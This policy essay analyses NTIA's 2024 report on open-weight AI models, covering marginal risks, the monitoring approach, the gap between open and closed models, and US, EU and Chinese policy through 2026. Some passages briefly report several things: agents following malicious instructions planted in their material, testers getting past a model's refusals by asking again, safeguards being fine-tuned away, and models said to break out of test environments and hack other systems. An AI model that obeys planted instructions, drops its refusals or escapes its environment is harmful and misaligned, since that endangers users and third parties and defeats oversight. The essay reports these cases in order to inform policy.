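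Foreign armed forces can run American open models without the developer's knowledge, and could use them for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had built models of similar performance using Llama's architecture and training process. NTIA nevertheless called the effect on military research unknown. Estimating it would require knowing what foreign countries could have built without the American models.

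### Disinformation and discrimination

Open models make it cheaper to produce propaganda, but NTIA reported disagreement over whether cost was the main obstacle. Some researchers thought propagandists have more trouble reaching an audience than writing the material. Closed models can also be used to deceive voters. In January 2024, someone used a proprietary voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. NTIA concluded that the open models within its scope might not make political deepfakes much worse, though later models could.

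Open weights pose a particular danger of discrimination because a company can fine-tune away a model's safeguards against bias and then use it for lending or health care with little oversight. But the same civil rights laws apply whether the model is open or closed, and researchers can look for bias more thoroughly if they have the weights. NTIA didn't find enough evidence to tell whether open models change the overall risk.

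### Sexual abuse imagery and the size threshold

The clearest added harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Users of open image models can produce it in unlimited amounts, which can overwhelm police and platform moderators. NTIA concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond that of closed models and older technologies. Someone did use a closed model to make the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but developers of closed models can block prompts and tighten filters after such misuse.

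One of the models involved was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's threshold of 10 billion. No open text-to-image model had more than 10 billion parameters at the time. By NTIA's own conditions, the abuse imagery shouldn't have counted as a marginal risk, because smaller models produce it just as well. NTIA included it anyway, explaining that it was extrapolating from models below the threshold. This was sensible, since the imagery was the best-documented harm, but it suggests that the conditions don't work well for this harm.

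The case also shows why restricting future weights would do little about some existing harms. People already have the image models, and many of those models run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the images and against the distribution of model versions made specifically for sexual imagery.

The size threshold was a problem for language models too. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, so it falls outside the definition. Yet on several benchmarks it beat Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model that is almost nine times larger and falls within the definition. As developers find better designs and training methods, smaller models can do what once took larger ones, and a fixed parameter count becomes a worse guide to danger. NTIA suggested also considering training data, computing power, the number of users and performance on specific tasks. Testing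 performance seems the most direct of these, though it takes more work than counting parameters.

### Benefits and competition

Weights are most clearly useful for research. With them, outsiders can study a model's internal workings, test its safeguards and check its developer's claims. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for the most thorough kind. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. Some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, also needs the training data.

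The economic benefits are less certain. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A start-up that builds on Llama 2 avoids that expense. NTIA therefore expected open weights to help companies that make applications, but doubted that they would much increase competition among developers of the most advanced models. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while planners of a national AI research resource had requested $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also saw a risk that open weights would create an illusion of competition while a few companies still controlled the chips and the talent.

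In the same month, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a more optimistic statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. They wrote that the history of open-source software offers "a vision of the value that could result" from open weights, including more innovation and competition. NTIA quoted the sentence in its report. The analogy is imperfect, however. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) told NTIA that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. The FTC's chair, Khan, also saw potential for competition in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, but said that it depended on certain conditions and noted how much talent, computing power and data a foundation model requires.

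The FTC later removed the staff statement from its website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. But the new administration's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, Gail Slater, expressed a similar view in September 2025. She said that a truly open model can promote competition "if done correctly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

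None of these officials measured the benefit. Kapoor and colleagues, who were sympathetic to open models, wrote that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented. The evidence for the benefits was therefore also incomplete, which weakens the case for treating only the risks as unproven.

### Evidence since 2024

In a January 2024 assessment that NTIA cited, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to help mainly attackers who were already capable, at least in finding and exploiting software flaws. In November 2026 the center reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new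 in kind, and the center thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that criminals use open models, which was still partly speculation in 2024. It doesn't measure marginal risk, because the center didn't estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without open weights. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers had an alternative, but if that access was scarce or expensive, cheap open models could account for much of the increase.

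In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial tests one part of marginal risk, what AI adds to what people can do without it, but doesn't compare open models with closed ones. The result fits NTIA's finding of no uplift and extends it from information to practical work. However, a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025.

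Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company treated this closed model as having reached its risk threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. A judgment about one closed model doesn't directly measure the marginal risk of open weights, but it does make NTIA's 2024 finding a poor guide to current models. If Anthropic's safeguards work, an open model with the same abilities and no safeguards would add a risk that the closed one doesn't.

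## Monitoring open weights instead of restricting them

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three policies the agency considered in the July report: restricting the release of weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or perhaps promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out permanently.

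The government could have restricted open weights in several ways. The strictest rule would stop a developer from offering a model to the public, even through a programming interface. A milder rule would let people use the model on the developer's servers but not download it. The government could also require a license before release, or order hosting sites to keep certain weights off their platforms. NTIA thought existing export control law might allow some of this but didn't examine the legal question in detail. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

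Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would burden developers least. But NTIA worried that officials would then learn little about the risks and have few ways to respond. NTIA also acknowledged drawbacks to monitoring. The government would need many specialists, small companies would have to report more, and a badly run program could use up money without reducing risk. The final recommendation borrows a little from the third option, promoting openness, since NTIA also wanted federal support for research on open models and suggested subsidies.

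### Collect, compare, act

The first step is to collect evidence. NTIA wanted agencies to study the best closed models as well as open ones, because what closed models can do today is a good guide to what open models will do later. It called such early signs leading indicators; another is how quickly open models are catching up on complex tasks. NTIA also asked the government to decide which models developers should test before publishing the weights, and to keep a file on each serious risk, including unlikely ones. Each file would contain indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses.

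Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. If closed models can first perform a task in January and open models can first perform it in September, the runway is eight months. A restriction on weights has to come within that period to be very effective.

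The last step is to act. NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening only when the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Even then, restricting the weights might be the wrong response. For some risks, NTIA preferred controls on dangerous materials, better filters for phishing emails, or tighter limits on access to datasets on weapons.

### The weapons grid

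In an appendix, NTIA showed how the process might work for one risk, that AI enables more people to build a weapon. Evaluators ask how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get, then use the answers to find a cell in a grid. NTIA meant the grid's entries as illustrations and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
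|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
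| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for certain classes. "Materials" means restricting the supplies. "Fine-tuning" means imposing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

Under the grid, the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials if someone with a specialized master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials that a specialty supplier may legally sell to anyone. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the government would not need to act. If an average person could make the weapon with heavily regulated materials, restricting the models would be the only remaining option.

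The choice between restricting models and controlling materials depends on whether evaluators found the ability in a closed or an open model, which the grid doesn't show. If they found it in a closed model, both options are available, because open models may still be months behind. If they found it in a model that people have already downloaded, restricting weights can only limit later and perhaps better models, but controls on materials would still work. An agency that waited for an open model to cross the threshold would therefore have lost the chance to restrict that model's weights.

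### How long the runway is

In 2024 it was reasonable to expect open models to remain well behind the leading ones for a long time. Withers told NTIA that rising costs and greater secrecy might increase the lag. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outside data put the general gap at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing.

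AISI's July 2026 study of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is more useful because the institute ran the tests itself. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

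The network result is weaker evidence, since it rests on fewer tests and a model may stall because it plans badly rather than because it can't hack. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. On the other hand, the comparison uses closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open developers may take longer to copy. The estimate doesn't cover biology or any other field.

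The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again.

Four to seven months gives a government little time to act. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new ability comes out on 1 January. If evaluators take two months to establish what it can do and an agency takes three more to issue a restriction, the restriction arrives on 1 June. That is two months before an open model with the same ability if the gap is seven months, but a month after it if the gap is four. Testing closed models before release would start the process earlier, which is the best argument for NTIA's interest in closed models.

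New legislation would take longer still. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, one of three bills before Congress in December 2026, would start 18 months after passage, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the cyber lag held, an ability that appeared in a closed model on the day the act passed would reach open models 11 to 14 months before most of the act applied. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese, and an American order can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

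It is useful to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, even when restricting them is impossible. AISI treats this lag mainly as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This fits NTIA's preference for downstream measures, and is probably a more realistic use of a few months' warning than trying to restrict the weights.

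Another way to deal with late warnings is to ask for evidence of safety before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe its developer has shown it to be. NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, and this proposal moves much of it to the developer. It would reduce the need for a long lead time, but it would delay some harmless models, and it too would work only where developers are subject to the rule.

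### Who did the monitoring

NTIA conceded that the government couldn't yet track many of the risks or deal with them well. Much of its advice was therefore to hire people. It expected the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to test leading models before and after release.

The institute did some of this. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models, and it and its British counterpart later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These were closed models, so the tests could serve as leading indicators in NTIA's sense. The institute had planned such tests before NTIA's July report came out, so they weren't a result of its advice.

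In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on foreign models. That September CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which found that agents built on the most secure of the three were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. This mainly endangers the people who use the model, whereas NTIA had been at least as interested in the harm a user could do to others.

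CAISI and its predecessor thus carried out part of the first step, but neither tied its published results to a threshold at which the government would restrict weights. CAISI also had no basis in statute. A draft bill in June 2026 would have given it one, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The same month, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposal by OpenAI, that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories to cover.

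### Reactions and the fight over SB 1047

NTIA's recommendation gave advocates of open models most of what they had asked for in their comments, and its plan to assess risks also suited Google and Microsoft. MIRI had the most reason to be dissatisfied. If unexpected abilities are as hard to rule out as MIRI had warned, evaluators may miss a dangerous one in a closed model, and much of the time before open models catch up could pass before anyone notices it.

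The July report came out while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. The bill would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and required them to be able to shut a model down completely (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but open-source developers still worried about the liability provisions.

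Opponents of SB 1047 could now cite a federal agency that saw no case for restricting open weights, but this was of limited help because the bill wouldn't have banned their release. The bill would also have required outside audits, which NTIA was willing to make compulsory where appropriate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialized models that are just as dangerous. NTIA had made much the same criticism of parameter counts, though Newsom may have reached his view independently.

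The European Union began regulating open models without waiting for thresholds of the kind NTIA proposed. Its AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Britain has relied mostly on AISI's testing and on existing regulators. In 2025 its government also proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. That proposal is based on a model's purpose, so it doesn't cover general open models.

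### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The policy closest to NTIA's advice was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. It required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights, because the department judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. NTIA, which is part of the department, had reached the same conclusion less than six months earlier. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

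Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in promoting open models. It left the decision to release weights to developers and called for a federal environment that supports open models. It directed NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them, and CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. This combination of open release and evaluation resembles NTIA's approach, but the administration had a different motive. It wanted American open models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones did.

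Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the administration mostly dismissed national security worries about AI until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In June the administration issued an export directive against two Anthropic models that customers could reach only through hosted services. The government could enforce the directive because a hosted model can be switched off, and Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down. Such an order would do little against weights already on thousands of private machines.

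Open weights became a subject of public dispute in July, when some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Technology companies defended open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares them with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business, replied that it had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

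In August the administration completed the framework for the voluntary testing that Trump had ordered in June. Ramkumar reports in the Wall Street Journal that it asks only the makers of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities to submit them before release. American open-weight models are exempt. Testing closed models is partly in line with NTIA's advice, because the results give early warning about open ones. But NTIA also wanted criteria for testing some models before their weights became public. The exemption does little harm while American open models trail the closed ones. If an American open model became the most capable in some dangerous skill, the government would have no test planned before its release, which nobody could reverse.

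Congress was also moving to promote American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a September bill to encourage their use and publicize the risks of Chinese models. Chinese laboratories had become the default source of open weights worldwide, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026).

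Beijing may narrow that supply itself. In July 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. In October China published draft export controls, which CNAS saw in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible turn away from the country's long support for open models. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports ("Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry", AsiaOne, October 2026). If China did hold back its best weights, the runway would probably lengthen for reasons that had little to do with American officials.

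### The three bills of December 2026

Three frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

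All three go beyond NTIA's 2024 advice to gather evidence first and impose restrictions only if the evidence justified them. Their sponsors point to recent events instead. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act's outline, quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The evaluators would nonetheless give the government much of the monitoring capacity that NTIA found missing.

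The dispute over open weights is about how general AI rules would affect them. An approval requirement would make developers of advanced open models get the government's permission before publishing them, which is one of the restrictions NTIA advised against in 2024. With liability rules, lawmakers have to decide whether the original developer should pay if a stranger fine-tunes an open model and it then attacks a company's network, a difficulty that also arose with SB 1047. The Commerce Secretary could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to stop an open release only after learning of the danger beforehand, and the routine testing most likely to reveal it might not begin for 18 months.

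Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs across many industries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the August exemption, under which those developers faced less federal scrutiny than their closed competitors, but it would become more plausible if Congress required approval for every advanced release.
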